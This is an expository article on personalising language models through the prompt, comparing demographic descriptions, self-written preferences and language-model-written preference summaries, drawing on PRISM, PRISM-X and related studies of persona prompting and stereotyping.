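# Personalising language models through the prompt: demographic descriptions and preference summaries

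## What it means to personalise a model through its prompt

Prompt-based personalisation adapts a language model to one person by putting information about that person in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model produces text by continuing the prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). In a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, the prompt starts with a system prompt, which tells the model how to behave and may describe the user. The conversation so far comes next, followed by the question the user has just typed.

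According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text that opens every conversation in the Claude apps supplies current information, such as the company's latest models, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), one of the system prompts Anthropic publishes, begins with product facts, such as which model the person has selected and which apps give access to it. Personalisation begins when a company adds lines that, unlike these facts, depend on who is typing.

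Lines about the user affect the output in the same way as any other text in the prompt. The model generates each new token based on all the text before it, so the sentence "the user is vegetarian" makes a recipe without meat more likely.

### Context and weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it is given when it answers. Either can be used to personalise it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 530 people judged models personalised to them, classifies methods by which of the two they use. Context-based methods supply user information explicitly, as extra input when the model answers, while weight-based methods encode user-specific behaviour implicitly, in numbers that the model learns.

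When a model is personalised through its prompt, all users share one set of weights. The product sends the user's information with each conversation, and the model keeps none of it afterwards. This makes mistakes easy to fix. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company's old name, which the user corrects in one short file so that every later conversation has the right one. Users can also move the text between products. Google's *Make the switch* explains how to have a rival app write a summary of one's preferences and paste it into Gemini, and Anthropic offers the same kind of import for Claude. Nobody can directly edit a wrong fact in a model's weights, and the usual remedy is more training. However, Kirk and colleagues point out that learned numbers can capture preferences that people reveal in their ratings but never put into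 words.

Soft tokens are a borderline case between personalising a model through its prompt and through its weights. They are learned vectors placed before the prompt that act like words but don't correspond to any. They enter the model where text would, but only training can produce them, and Kirk and colleagues group them with weight-based methods.

Companies also train on some of what users type. This training improves general skills for every user, and it is easy to confuse with storing a particular user's information in the weights. That information still has to reach the model through the context. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice-president, describes asking Gemini for his family minivan's number plate while queuing at a tyre shop. Gemini found it in a photograph. Woodward says that Google used the photograph to produce the reply but does not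 directly train on it. Google does train on prompts and replies, after filtering or obscuring personal data, so that the model gets better at locating a number plate when someone asks for one. Similarly, *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* says that OpenAI uses information from people's custom instructions to teach the model to adapt to such instructions "without overdoing it".

### What goes into the prompt

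Products and researchers draw on four main kinds of user information:

- A demographic description is a short statement of attributes such as age, gender, education and employment. It mentions no preference at all, so the model has to infer what a 34-year-old teacher might like in an answer.
- Self-written preferences are the user's own statement of how an AI should behave. They are direct, but they cover only what the person thought to mention.
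- Retrieved past examples are passages from the user's earlier conversations, or earlier answers with the user's verdict on them. Software searches these out because they bear on the present request.
- A preference summary is a short text about what the person likes in answers. A language model, the summariser, writes it from the person's past choices, ratings and comments.

In practice, the information a user saves can mix these kinds. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* suggests three things a user might save: "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and reminders that the user owns no car and that the user teaches English. The first is an instruction. The last is part of a demographic description, and Gemini has to infer how it should affect an answer.

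### How the products do it

Custom instructions are the simplest mechanism. The user types preferences into a box in the settings, and the product applies them to that user's chats. ChatGPT's box holds 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) advises people to put stable preferences in custom instructions, such as their role and preferred tone, and to describe the current task in the chat. OpenAI doesn't offer custom instructions to developers who call the models from their own programs, and recommends system messages "for a similar effect". Claude also has an account-wide box, called "Instructions for Claude" in Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*, as well as separate instructions for individual projects and "styles" that control tone and format.

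Memory is text that the product collects by itself. OpenAI's first version, in April 2024, saved individual facts during a conversation, mostly when the user asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that these notes went stale. Since April 2025, a background process has also synthesised information from many past chats. In 2026 OpenAI released a stronger version, whose output users can inspect and correct on a summary page. The process also updates entries over time, so a note that a user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. The result is close to a preference summary, but it draws on everything a person has discussed, whereas researchers usually start from explicit judgements of answers. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response.

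Claude now saves memory topic by topic during the conversation. An older version, which some organisations still have, writes one summary of a user's chats every 24 hours and supplies it to each new conversation outside a project. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats and bring relevant passages into the current one, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude's memory leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity by default. Unless users switch these topics on, the stored text lacks several of the attributes a researcher might put in a demographic description.

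Gemini has the broadest access to a person's records. Its Personal Intelligence feature, which Google launched as a beta in January 2026, can draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that Gemini 3 can take in a million tokens at once, but one person's emails and photographs often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which software selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant to the request. Google's *Personal Intelligence* describes a further step, deciding whether past chats, instructions or connected apps would help with a given answer at all.

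Personalisation can fail when a model applies a true fact about the user too widely. Venkatachary describes a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee shops. It can also fail when the model infers something false. Woodward imagines someone who has hundreds of photographs from a golf course but no interest in golf, and was only there because of a son. More information in the prompt creates more opportunities for both errors. Google lets users regenerate a reply without personalisation.

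When personalisation works, it can change an answer substantially. OpenAI compares answers with and without memory to a request for help with a few free days in Singapore. The plain answer suggests well-known sights and hawker centres. The personalised one focuses on wildlife photography, with air-conditioned breaks and restaurants where a solo diner can get a proper table. In a second demonstration, about flash equipment for underwater photography, the plain answer explains how to check compatibility, while the personalised one names a part that fits the user's camera and housing. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it helps.

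They also show the easier half of the problem. Anyone would prefer the answer that fits their camera, because the plain answer lacked a fact it needed. Research on preferences studies cases where no such fact is missing, but two people who ask the same question might still want answers that differ in tone, detail or willingness to take a side. This research needs a record of both which answers people liked and who those people were.

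### The PRISM dataset

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in 2023 and published in 2024, is one of the few datasets with both participants' demographics and their preferences. They recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. The British and American samples, 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Another 33 country-specific studies covered the rest of the world. Even so, the participants skew white, Western and English-speaking.

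Each participant first filled in a survey about standard demographics and experience with language models. The survey also asked participants to describe their values and to state, in two to five sentences, how an AI should behave. These statements are the self-written preferences, called the "system string" in the PRISM data.

Participants then held conversations with the models, some on any subject they liked, some on their values and some on a controversial topic. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The underlying score from 1 to 100 was hidden so that numbers would not anchor the judgement. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two alternative answers at every further turn, and the participant rated those too. This produced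 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of answers from 21 models, all at the frontier in 2023.

That averages about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. This is a lot of data by the standards of the field, but still little from which to learn what one individual likes, especially as the ratings are spread across whatever subjects came up. The researchers also instructed the models to keep answers under 50 words, to reduce fatigue and to stop length from distorting the ratings. The limit was sensible, but it means that PRISM provides little information about how long an answer each person wants, and that a model trained on it learns only from short answers.

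Other collections of human feedback are larger, but most are of no use here. Kirk and colleagues name HH-RLHF, an early set of human comparisons between answers, and Chatbot Arena and WildChat, two later collections of conversations. All three lack stable user identifiers or rich information about the user, probably because their makers needed neither. One can write a record of feedback as (*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂, *u*), where *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ the answer the person preferred, *y*₂ the answer the person rejected and *u* the information about the person. Standard preference fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights so that it favours the preferred answers, uses only the first three. Someone training one model for everybody therefore doesn't need *u*, and collecting it means surveying people, tracking them across conversations and looking after personal data. A newer exception is Community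 Alignment, a multilingual dataset with 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries.

### Two tests of success

Discussions of personalisation often fail to distinguish prediction from generation. In a prediction test, a system receives *x*, *u* and both answers, and has to identify which answer the person chose. In a generation test, a model receives *x* and *u* and writes an answer, which the person judges against answers from other models.

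Prediction can be tested on existing data, without collecting new responses. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a participant's profile and the participant's conversations with four models, and had it rank the four as that participant would. It put the right favourite first in 40.1% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Perfect accuracy is not a fair standard, because people are not perfectly consistent. The favourite implied by participants' ratings matched the favourite in their rankings only 68.8% of the time. Chance is too low a standard, because a predictor can beat it by spotting answers that nearly everybody prefers, while knowing nothing about the individual. Comparing the same predictor with and without *u* is more informative, because it shows how much *u* improves the predictions.

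Generation is a harder test than prediction and closer to what users experience, because the information in the prompt has to improve the answer. A model might have enough information to pick a person's favourite from a finished list and still write something bland, or overuse a personal detail by mentioning coffee shops too often. Because recruiting people to judge fresh answers is slow and expensive, many studies use a simulated user, which is a language model told to play a particular person. The simulated user has to predict what that person would prefer, so its judgments can be no more reliable than those predictions.

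Researchers usually report the results of generation tests in one of two units. One is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. If 200 people each compare a personalised answer with a generic one and 110 prefer the personalised answer, the personalised model's win rate is 110/200, or 55%. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a 55% win rate could easily be due to chance even if the two models were evenly matched at 50%.

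An odds ratio is more convenient when people choose among several models, because it compares each model with one reference model. On the opening turn in *PRISM-X*, participants picked the model with user information in its prompt in 17.7% of trials and the generic model, which had none, in 22.0%. Dividing 17.7 by 22.0 gives 0.80, the odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report. A value of 1 would mean that people chose the two equally often, and a value below 1 means that they chose the model with user information less often. Dividing 17.7 by the sum of 17.7 and 22.0 gives a win rate of 44.6%. This assumes that removing the other two models would not change the ratio between these two shares, and the statistical model behind the odds ratio is based on the same assumption. By the same conversion, an odds ratio of 1.5 corresponds to a win rate of 60%, and an odds ratio of 2 to a win rate of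 67%.

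## Demographic descriptions in the prompt

Demographic descriptions are the easiest user information to collect. A new user can give age, gender, education and employment in a short form, whereas a preference summary needs a record of past choices. The drawback is that the model has to rely on what it learned in training about retired people in general to decide how to answer a user described as "retired".

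### From survey fields to a system prompt

Kirk and colleagues took their descriptions from the survey that participants filled in for PRISM. They joined each participant's answers into a single line of field names and values. In the example they publish, the participant is 55–64 years old, male, vocationally educated, retired, never married and a native speaker of English.

This line fills a gap in a system prompt that is otherwise the same for everyone. The prompt opens with an instruction to hold a conversation while tailoring tone and content to the context and the user's preference. The words "The user has the following demographic information" come next, followed by the line itself. The last instruction is to reply to the user's latest message in around 50 words.

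The generic model's prompt lacks both the user description and the instruction to tailor answers, so either could explain a difference between the two models' answers. For example, an instruction to tailor its tone might make a model chattier with everybody. The demographic template also lacks a rule, which Kirk and colleagues included in their template for preference summaries, against mentioning the user description, so the model could begin an answer with "As a retired man".

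The safest inferences about this man concern his circumstances. He doesn't need simplified English. If he asks how to manage stress, the advice shouldn't depend on his having a boss or a wife. His vocational education might be a reason to use concrete examples instead of academic vocabulary, but that is a guess about a very large group, and he could find the result condescending. The line omits his country, so it gives no basis for inferring which pension rules or health service apply to him.

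None of the six facts indicates whether he likes long or short answers, or whether he wants the model to take a side. GPT-4o, which wrote the preference summaries for the experiment, learned more from his past choices. It concluded that he favours concise, neutral answers and tends to reject those that offer opinions. It also noted that he dislikes slang, which a model might have guessed from his age.

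### How much the attributes explain

A demographic description is useful to the extent that people who share an attribute have similar tastes, and that those tastes differ from other people's. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this in ten datasets in which several people, called annotators, had labelled the same texts, for example by rating the toxicity of a tweet or the politeness of an email. For each dataset they fitted a regression that predicts a label from the annotator's attributes and gives each text its own baseline, so that differences between texts aren't counted as differences between people. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in the labels. The texts explained up to about 70%, and neither explained the remaining 25% to 70%.

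Attributes help even less in predicting what one person will say than these shares suggest. If attributes explain a share *R*² of the variance, knowing them reduces the typical prediction error to √(1 − *R*²) of its former size. In the best case, 10.6%, the error shrinks by only about 5%. For politeness, which is near the low end, attributes explained 1.4% of the variance and the texts explained 44%, so attributes accounted for only 2.5% of the variance that the texts left unexplained.

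Attributes can explain far more than this, as in a 2012 American election survey where they explained 72% of the variance in how people voted for president. However, both that figure and the 10.6% came from attributes that included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Among the datasets with only standard demographics, the highest figure was 9.7%, for judgements of whether behaviour described on Reddit was socially acceptable. Preferences between chatbot answers are probably more like these judgements than like votes, except perhaps when the conversation is about party politics.

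### What prompting with a description achieves

Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*. They gave 17 models, all long since superseded, texts from seven datasets and asked how a person of a given gender, race, age, education and political affiliation would label each one. In the most extreme case, the descriptions changed more than 80% of a small model's labels on one dataset. But they found no significant correlation between how many labels changed and how much performance improved. The choice of model also affected the labels more than the choice between "male" and "female" in the prompt.

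Two of the datasets included the annotators' real attributes. On these, the description made the two best models one to four percentage points more accurate at predicting individual annotators' labels, but they still got more than half of the labels wrong.

Beck and colleagues found larger gains, of up to eight points, when they combined the labels from several descriptions by majority vote and compared the result with the dataset's agreed label. These gains probably did not come from information about the annotators. Five of the datasets lacked the necessary attributes, so they used descriptions of people who had labelled a different dataset, and accuracy still rose on some of the five, by six points in one case. Voting over several slightly different prompts may simply even out a model's errors. The descriptions lowered accuracy on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text is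 for or against something.

Hu and Collier ran a similar test on four datasets and reported results for six of the larger models of the time. On one set of five-point toxicity ratings, adding the annotator's attributes reduced the average error across the six models by 0.14 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from Llama-2-70b, which had no instruction tuning (training to follow requests) and whose error fell from a very poor 1.70 to 0.91. The error of GPT-4, usually the best of the six, rose slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74.

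The attributes helped most with texts on which annotators disagreed often but only slightly. A description could, for example, correctly move a model's prediction from 3 to 4, but it helped less when the person's rating was at the opposite end of the scale from the model's initial prediction.

Hu and Collier then turned to the election survey, where attributes predict the answers to some questions well and to others badly. The more variance the attributes explained in their regression, the more of it the prompted models captured. One of the best models captured about 81% of the variance that the regression explained. When the attributes explained less than 10% of the variance, the models often captured none of it. Large models can therefore use a description when it is informative, but it is uninformative for most judgements about texts.

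These are all prediction tests, in which a model tries to answer as the person would. In PRISM-X, models wrote for the person instead, and participants chose the prompted models less often than the generic one.

### Training a model to use descriptions

These results might be weak because models don't know enough about how groups differ, in which case training could help. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on five datasets containing 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. The model learned to predict the label each annotator gave a text. One version used only the text as input, while others added the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both.

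The first test used new texts but annotators the model had seen in training. The description improved the predictions on all five tasks, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding the description to the ID made no substantial difference. An ID number means nothing in itself, so the model can only have used it to recall what it had learned about that annotator. The description seems to have worked the same way, since it helped mainly with annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the data and could therefore serve as an ID.

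The second test used annotators who were absent from training. For these annotators, adding the demographic description barely improved the model's predictions over the text alone. This suggests the model had not learned how groups, such as older women with degrees, tend to judge offensiveness.

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, report what looks like the opposite result. They used the Singaporean part of the World Values Survey, in which 2,012 people answered questions about religion, politics, trust and similar subjects. Their prompts told a model that it was a typical Singaporean from a particular subgroup, such as Chinese Buddhists. An answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer in that subgroup. Without further training, GPT-4.1 got 57.4% right and seven small open models averaged 45.0%. Tan and colleagues then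 fine-tuned the small models on 50 subgroups, which raised their average to 62.4% when tested on 48 others.

Both results can hold, because the two studies predict different things. Suppose 40% of Chinese Buddhists choose "agree" on some question and no other answer is as common. A model that predicts "agree" is right by Tan and colleagues' standard, which uses the group's most common answer. Orlikowski and colleagues score every individual label, so by their standard the same prediction is wrong for the other 60%.

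The subject matter also differs. Groups give very different answers to some survey questions. When asked how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor, Singaporeans over 65 most often chose 10 out of 10, while those aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5. A description gives the model more information about a person's answer to this question than about how polite they want an email to be.

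The Singapore study also uses "unseen" in a weaker sense. Its unseen subgroups are new combinations of attributes that appeared in training. The models were trained on data from Buddhists, ethnic Chinese people and Buddhist women, then tested on Chinese Buddhists, many of whose answers had already contributed to the training data through the larger groups.

Finally, the 214 questions were the same in training and testing. On 49 of them, every subgroup had the same most common answer, so a model could learn that answer and ignore the description. Orlikowski and colleagues faced the same problem, since their unseen annotators could have labelled texts in the training data. Their text-only version shows how much a model gains from familiarity with the texts, and it did about as well as the versions with descriptions. Tan and colleagues compare models before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't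 separate the effect of familiarity with the questions from the effect of the descriptions. Some of the 17.4 points may therefore come from learning what Singaporeans in general think.

The gain also mostly disappeared when the models wrote free-text answers. An AI judge compared these answers with GPT-4.1's, and fine-tuning raised the small models' average win rate by only 1.1 points. This figure is more relevant to a chatbot, because its users want written answers rather than numbers on a survey scale.

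### Stereotypes

Models often overreact to an uninformative description, when ignoring it would do little harm. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models with groups of annotators who had rated how intimate, offensive or polite various texts were. For each text, they recorded the probability a model assigned to each point on the five-point scale, first with no description and then with one such as "woman". They compared both results with the ratings that members of the group had given.

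Their similarity measure starts with the distance between the model's distribution and the group's, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it would move. They divide this distance by four, the largest possible on a five-point scale, and subtract the result from 1 to get a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

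One of the texts is a Reddit comment that mocks old politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". With a woman's profile in the prompt, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", though only half the women had chosen it, and its similarity score against the women's ratings was 0.67. With a man's profile, it spread its probability more widely and scored 0.91 against the ratings of the four men.

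Without any description, the instruction-tuned models matched White and college-educated annotators best. Adding descriptions made little difference on average, but it moved the models closer to White annotators and to men, and further from women and from Asian and Black annotators. The match worsened most on offensiveness, where it fell by 0.087 for Black women, equivalent to moving about a third of the probability one step further from the women's real ratings.

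Occhipinti and colleagues also measured how much each group's ratings differed from the average annotator's, and compared this with how much the group's description changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings. The figures below are differences in mean rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group and rating | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
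| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian annotators, offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Describing the annotator as Black moved the models' ratings in the right direction, but about 50% too far. Women rated offensiveness almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the word "woman" in the prompt raised the models' ratings, as if women were more easily offended. Describing the annotator as Asian moved the models' politeness ratings in the wrong direction. A personalised chatbot with the same tendency might treat a colleague's blunt email as a serious matter because the user asking about it is a woman.

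In the base versions of these models, which have had no instruction tuning, descriptions improved the match with every group's ratings. This suggests that instruction tuning is one source of the problem. But base models overestimated offensiveness without a description, and most descriptions lowered their ratings, so the improvement doesn't show that they represent the groups' views better. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that whether a description helps or hurts depends on whether it happens to move the model's ratings towards or away from people's ratings in general.

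Tan and colleagues found similar unevenness in Singapore. Before fine-tuning, the small models correctly predicted the most common answer of Chinese people aged 16 to 24 48.9% of the time, against 38.1% for Malays aged 35 to 44. Fine-tuning raised accuracy for both groups and narrowed the average accuracy gap between the best and worst subgroups. But the gap relative to the best subgroup widened when measured by how far off the wrong answers were. The training set included every subgroup equally, so balanced data alone didn't remove the unevenness.

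### Whether a better format helps

Some researchers reply that much of the stereotyping comes from how the prompt presents the person. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that models stereotype less when the description is written as an interview in which the person answers questions about themselves. Signalling the group through a name instead of an explicit label also helped. This is plausible, because a bare label such as "a Black woman" gives the model no information about the person beyond their group. Occhipinti and colleagues based their group-by-group results on a single template that states the profile directly, so a better format might have reduced the harm they found.

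A better format can't add information, though. If it removes the exaggeration, the model is left with the real difference between groups, which is usually small. A name also conveys less than a description. It may suggest gender and ethnicity, but not that someone is retired. And a name can introduce information that a product is designed to exclude. Claude's memory leaves out gender identity by default, for example, but a first name in the prompt may still suggest the user's gender.

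Studies report different effects from rewording the prompt. Beck and colleagues rephrased their instruction without changing its meaning, and up to 35% of a model's labels changed. Hu and Collier reordered and paraphrased the attributes and found little difference in performance. Both findings can hold, because labels can change in both directions and leave overall accuracy the same. Users see individual answers rather than an average, so the share of changed labels better reflects their experience. The description was only partly responsible for the label changes Beck and colleagues found. On the dataset with the 35% figure, rephrasing changed 24% of the same model's labels when the prompt contained no description.

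*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two formats for describing a user to a model. Five models wrote plain-language summaries of medical research for 50 participants with no medical training. The models received each participant's survey answers either as structured metadata, a list of fields much like the PRISM-X line, or as a backstory, a first-person narrative that GPT-5.2 wrote from the same answers. The survey went well beyond demographics and included how familiar participants were with various diseases and which ones interested them.

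This richer information did help GPT-5.2 explain the terms participants had asked about. Its summaries covered 33% of their requests for a definition, background or example with no user information, 55% with the metadata and 53% with the backstory. In four of the five models, the backstory also brought the reading level closer to what participants were used to. But both formats made the models' added explanations less reliable. GPT-5.2's score for how well medical literature supported these explanations fell from 0.64 to 0.51 with the metadata and to 0.49 with the backstory.

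Chan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 look for summaries that introduced or reinforced biased framing of protected groups. Three of the models produced at least one such summary. Chan and colleagues pooled the results from these three and report that the odds of biased framing were about 31 times as high with the backstory as with the metadata (odds ratio 30.8).

That number should be treated with caution because it comes mainly from Qwen3-4B, the smallest model. Qwen3-4B produced biased framing in 6.5% of summaries with the backstory and in none with the metadata. MedGemma-27B did so in 0.7% with the backstory and none with the metadata. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 1.0% for the backstory and 1.5% for the metadata, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 produced no cases in either format. If each model wrote similar numbers of summaries in both formats, these percentages imply a pooled odds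 ratio of about 6, not 31. The judge was also unreliable, agreeing with the majority of four medical annotators only 60% of the time on a sample they reviewed.

Chan and colleagues don't claim that the narrative form caused the bias. Still, the backstory and the interview format both present the user in the first person, and only the interview reduced stereotyping. A company that wants to use either format would have to test it on its own model, because in Chan and colleagues' experiment the backstories that led to bias in Qwen3-4B caused no detected bias in GPT-5.2.

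## Preference summaries written by a language model

A preference summary draws on a person's past choices and comments, whereas a backstory restates their survey answers. The summariser compares the responses the person chose with those they rejected and writes a short profile, which goes into the prompt of every later conversation. It only has to run again when new feedback arrives.

### How PRISM-X made its summaries

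Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o five kinds of information about each participant: demographics, a self-written description of their values, their self-written preferences for AI, the chosen and rejected answers from their PRISM conversations, and any written comments. They told it to compare the answers in each group for structure, position taken and amount of information, to look for patterns across conversations, and to infer preferences the participant had never stated. GPT-4o had to write in neutral, academic paragraphs of at most 150 words each, with important features in bold.

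The instructions end with a sample of the desired output, which describes a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles", wants clarity and factuality, prefers neutral answers and dislikes negative language. Kirk and colleagues publish only one real profile, that of the retired man described earlier, and it uses nearly all of these phrases. GPT-4o may have copied them from the sample, but it seems likelier that the researchers based the sample on this man, because his own statement is about teamwork. If so, his profile is probably accurate. However, the same sample was also in the prompt for every other participant, which could have made their profiles more alike.

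The final prompt contains the same raw demographics as in the demographic condition, then the participant's self-written preferences, and then the summary, described as something the model can use "as a reference". If this prompt works better than a demographic description, the improvement could therefore come entirely from the participant's own words rather than from GPT-4o's summary of them.

In the published example, the template introduces the man's statement as the user's "personal preferences for AI models", but the statement is about how people achieve more when they work together. It reads like an answer to the survey's question about personal values. The profile mentions grammar and slang, which the statement doesn't, so he may have written another statement that the appendix leaves out. The printed statement alone would give a model little indication of how a belief in teamwork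 should affect an answer about, say, pensions.

### One profile, sentence by sentence

The man's profile has ten sentences. The table paraphrases each one and sorts it by what it could add to the prompt.

| Sentence | Content | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He is 55–64, male, vocationally educated, retired and never married | Restates the demographics |
| 2 | He values teamwork and unity | Restates his own statement |
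| 3 | He puts cooperation above individualism | GPT-4o's interpretation of his statement |
| 4 | He wants factual, clear and personalised answers | Almost anyone would want the first two, and the third gives no direction |
| 5 | He expects good structure and grammar, without slang or negative language | Mostly what almost anyone would want, but the dislike of slang and negativity could distinguish him |
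| 6 | He favours informative, concise answers | Conciseness could distinguish him |
| 7 | He rejects long-winded answers and subjective opinions | Could distinguish him |
| 8 | He likes the AI to stay neutral, especially on contentious topics | Could distinguish him |
| 9 | He wants objectivity without losing depth | Repeats sentence 8 and conflicts with sentence 6 |
| 10 | He wants professionalism, factual integrity and respect | What almost anyone would want |

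The first two sentences can't improve the answer, because the prompt already contains those facts a few lines earlier. The third goes beyond what he wrote. He praised teamwork but didn't mention individualism, and many people value both.

The requests for clear, factual and well-structured answers have a different weakness. If every participant's profile contained them, they might still make the answers more formal, for example, but they would change everyone's answers in the same way. A company could get that effect with one line in a system prompt shared by all users, and probably wouldn't need even that, since developers already train chat models on ratings from people who prefer clear and accurate answers. To personalise anything, a summary has to make the model answer this man differently from someone else who asks the same question.

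His remaining preferences are for short, neutral answers without slang or negative language. PRISM-X already limited answers to 50 words, which left little room to shorten them. Chat models also tend to stay neutral on contentious subjects by default, and they rarely use slang unless the user does. For many questions, this man's profile would therefore lead to much the same answer as no profile. It could matter if he asked whether to forgive his brother, since a generic model might recommend something and he would apparently prefer to hear the considerations. A profile would help more for a participant who wanted the model to take sides, because that preference differs more from the model's default behaviour.

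A more useful sentence would describe a behaviour and when it matters, for example "on moral questions he rejects answers that end with a recommendation, even short ones". GPT-4o may have been given enough of his choices to write this, but the procedure did not reward specific sentences over vague ones.

### Why past choices are hard to interpret

A choice between two answers rarely reveals the reason for it. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks what to eat tonight and prefers the answer "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". The person might be a vegetarian, might like enthusiasm or might want short answers. A second choice, between a long vegetarian recipe and a short one with beef, would help to show whether diet or length explains the first. Each PRISM participant has only a few conversations, which include such a distinguishing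 choice only by chance.

Balepur and colleagues studied how well models find these explanations, a task they call persona inference. They gave nine models a prompt with two answers and had each model write one sentence about a user who would prefer a specified answer. GPT-4o then read the sentence and tried to identify the intended answer. It succeeded 91% of the time with sentences from Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model they tested. GPT-4o's judgements matched those of three PhD students in 90% of cases.

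This result shows that models can write plausible explanations, but not that they find the true one. Balepur and colleagues also had the models explain why someone might prefer the answer the original raters rejected. For Llama 405B, these explanations were only six percentage points less accurate by the same test. If a model can explain either choice almost equally well, a convincing explanation is weak evidence about the person who made the choice.

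Balepur and colleagues added the explanations to existing preference datasets and used these to train Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that suit a described user. Eight people then wrote 144 descriptions of their own and rated answers written to suit them. They found this model better at meeting the described needs than one trained on the same preferences without explanations. Because these people stated their needs, the test measures how well a model follows a profile, not whether it can infer one.

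### From specific instructions to trained summarisers

The design that Kirk and colleagues adopted comes from *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models* (Richardson, Kar and colleagues, 2023). Most of Richardson's team worked at Amazon's Alexa division, where a voice assistant has to reply quickly and can't read a customer's whole history first. Their system stores a summary written in advance and adds it to a few past examples, which it retrieves when a request arrives.

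Their instructions to the summariser were narrower than those in PRISM-X. To predict a journalist's headlines, for instance, they asked for a template of the journalist's past headlines and added "don't tell me anything generic". They tested the method on six tasks from LaMP, a benchmark built from people's past writing and ratings. On most of the tasks, a small model did about as well with a summary and one retrieved example as with four examples and no summary.

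Summaries helped most clearly in guessing which of two papers a researcher had cited. Accuracy was 70.9% with four of the researcher's past papers in the prompt and 73.8% with only a GPT-3.5 summary listing the researcher's topics. In headline writing, replacing three of the four examples with a summary slightly reduced the overlap with the real headlines. A short text can probably convey a person's topics more easily than their writing style.

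Telling a summariser to be specific doesn't ensure that it picks the right details, and there are no correct summaries of people to train it on. Later methods therefore score a summary by how well another model can predict the person's behaviour when given that summary.

#### PLUS

Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, train the summariser together with a reward model, which scores answers to predict which one a person would prefer. They call the method PLUS. The summariser turns the user's past conversations *c* into a summary *z*. The reward model then gives a score *r* to each of two answers to a new prompt *x*, where *y*₁ is the answer the user preferred and *y*₂ the one the user rejected. Both models are trained to minimise the same quantity:

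*L* = −E[ log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₁ | *z*) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂ | *z*) ) ]

Here E is the average over the data, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^−*d*) converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the user prefers *y*₁. If a summary doesn't help and both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the summary helps the reward model score the preferred answer one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

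Training alternates between the two models. While the summariser is fixed, the reward model learns from its summaries through the usual small adjustments that reduce the loss. The summariser can't learn this way, because a summary consists of discrete words and the loss is unknown until the last word is written. Nam and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The summariser receives a higher reward for summaries that lead to better predictions, and becomes more likely to write similar ones.

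One of their tests uses artificial users, half of whom prefer to talk about cats and half about dogs. For a cat lover, the trained summariser wrote that the user is interested in cat behaviour and not in dogs. Before training, it wrote that the same kind of user "prefers short, factual information" and rejects detailed anecdotes. That earlier summary closely resembles the retired man's profile, and because the users are artificial, we know it missed the user's actual preference for cats.

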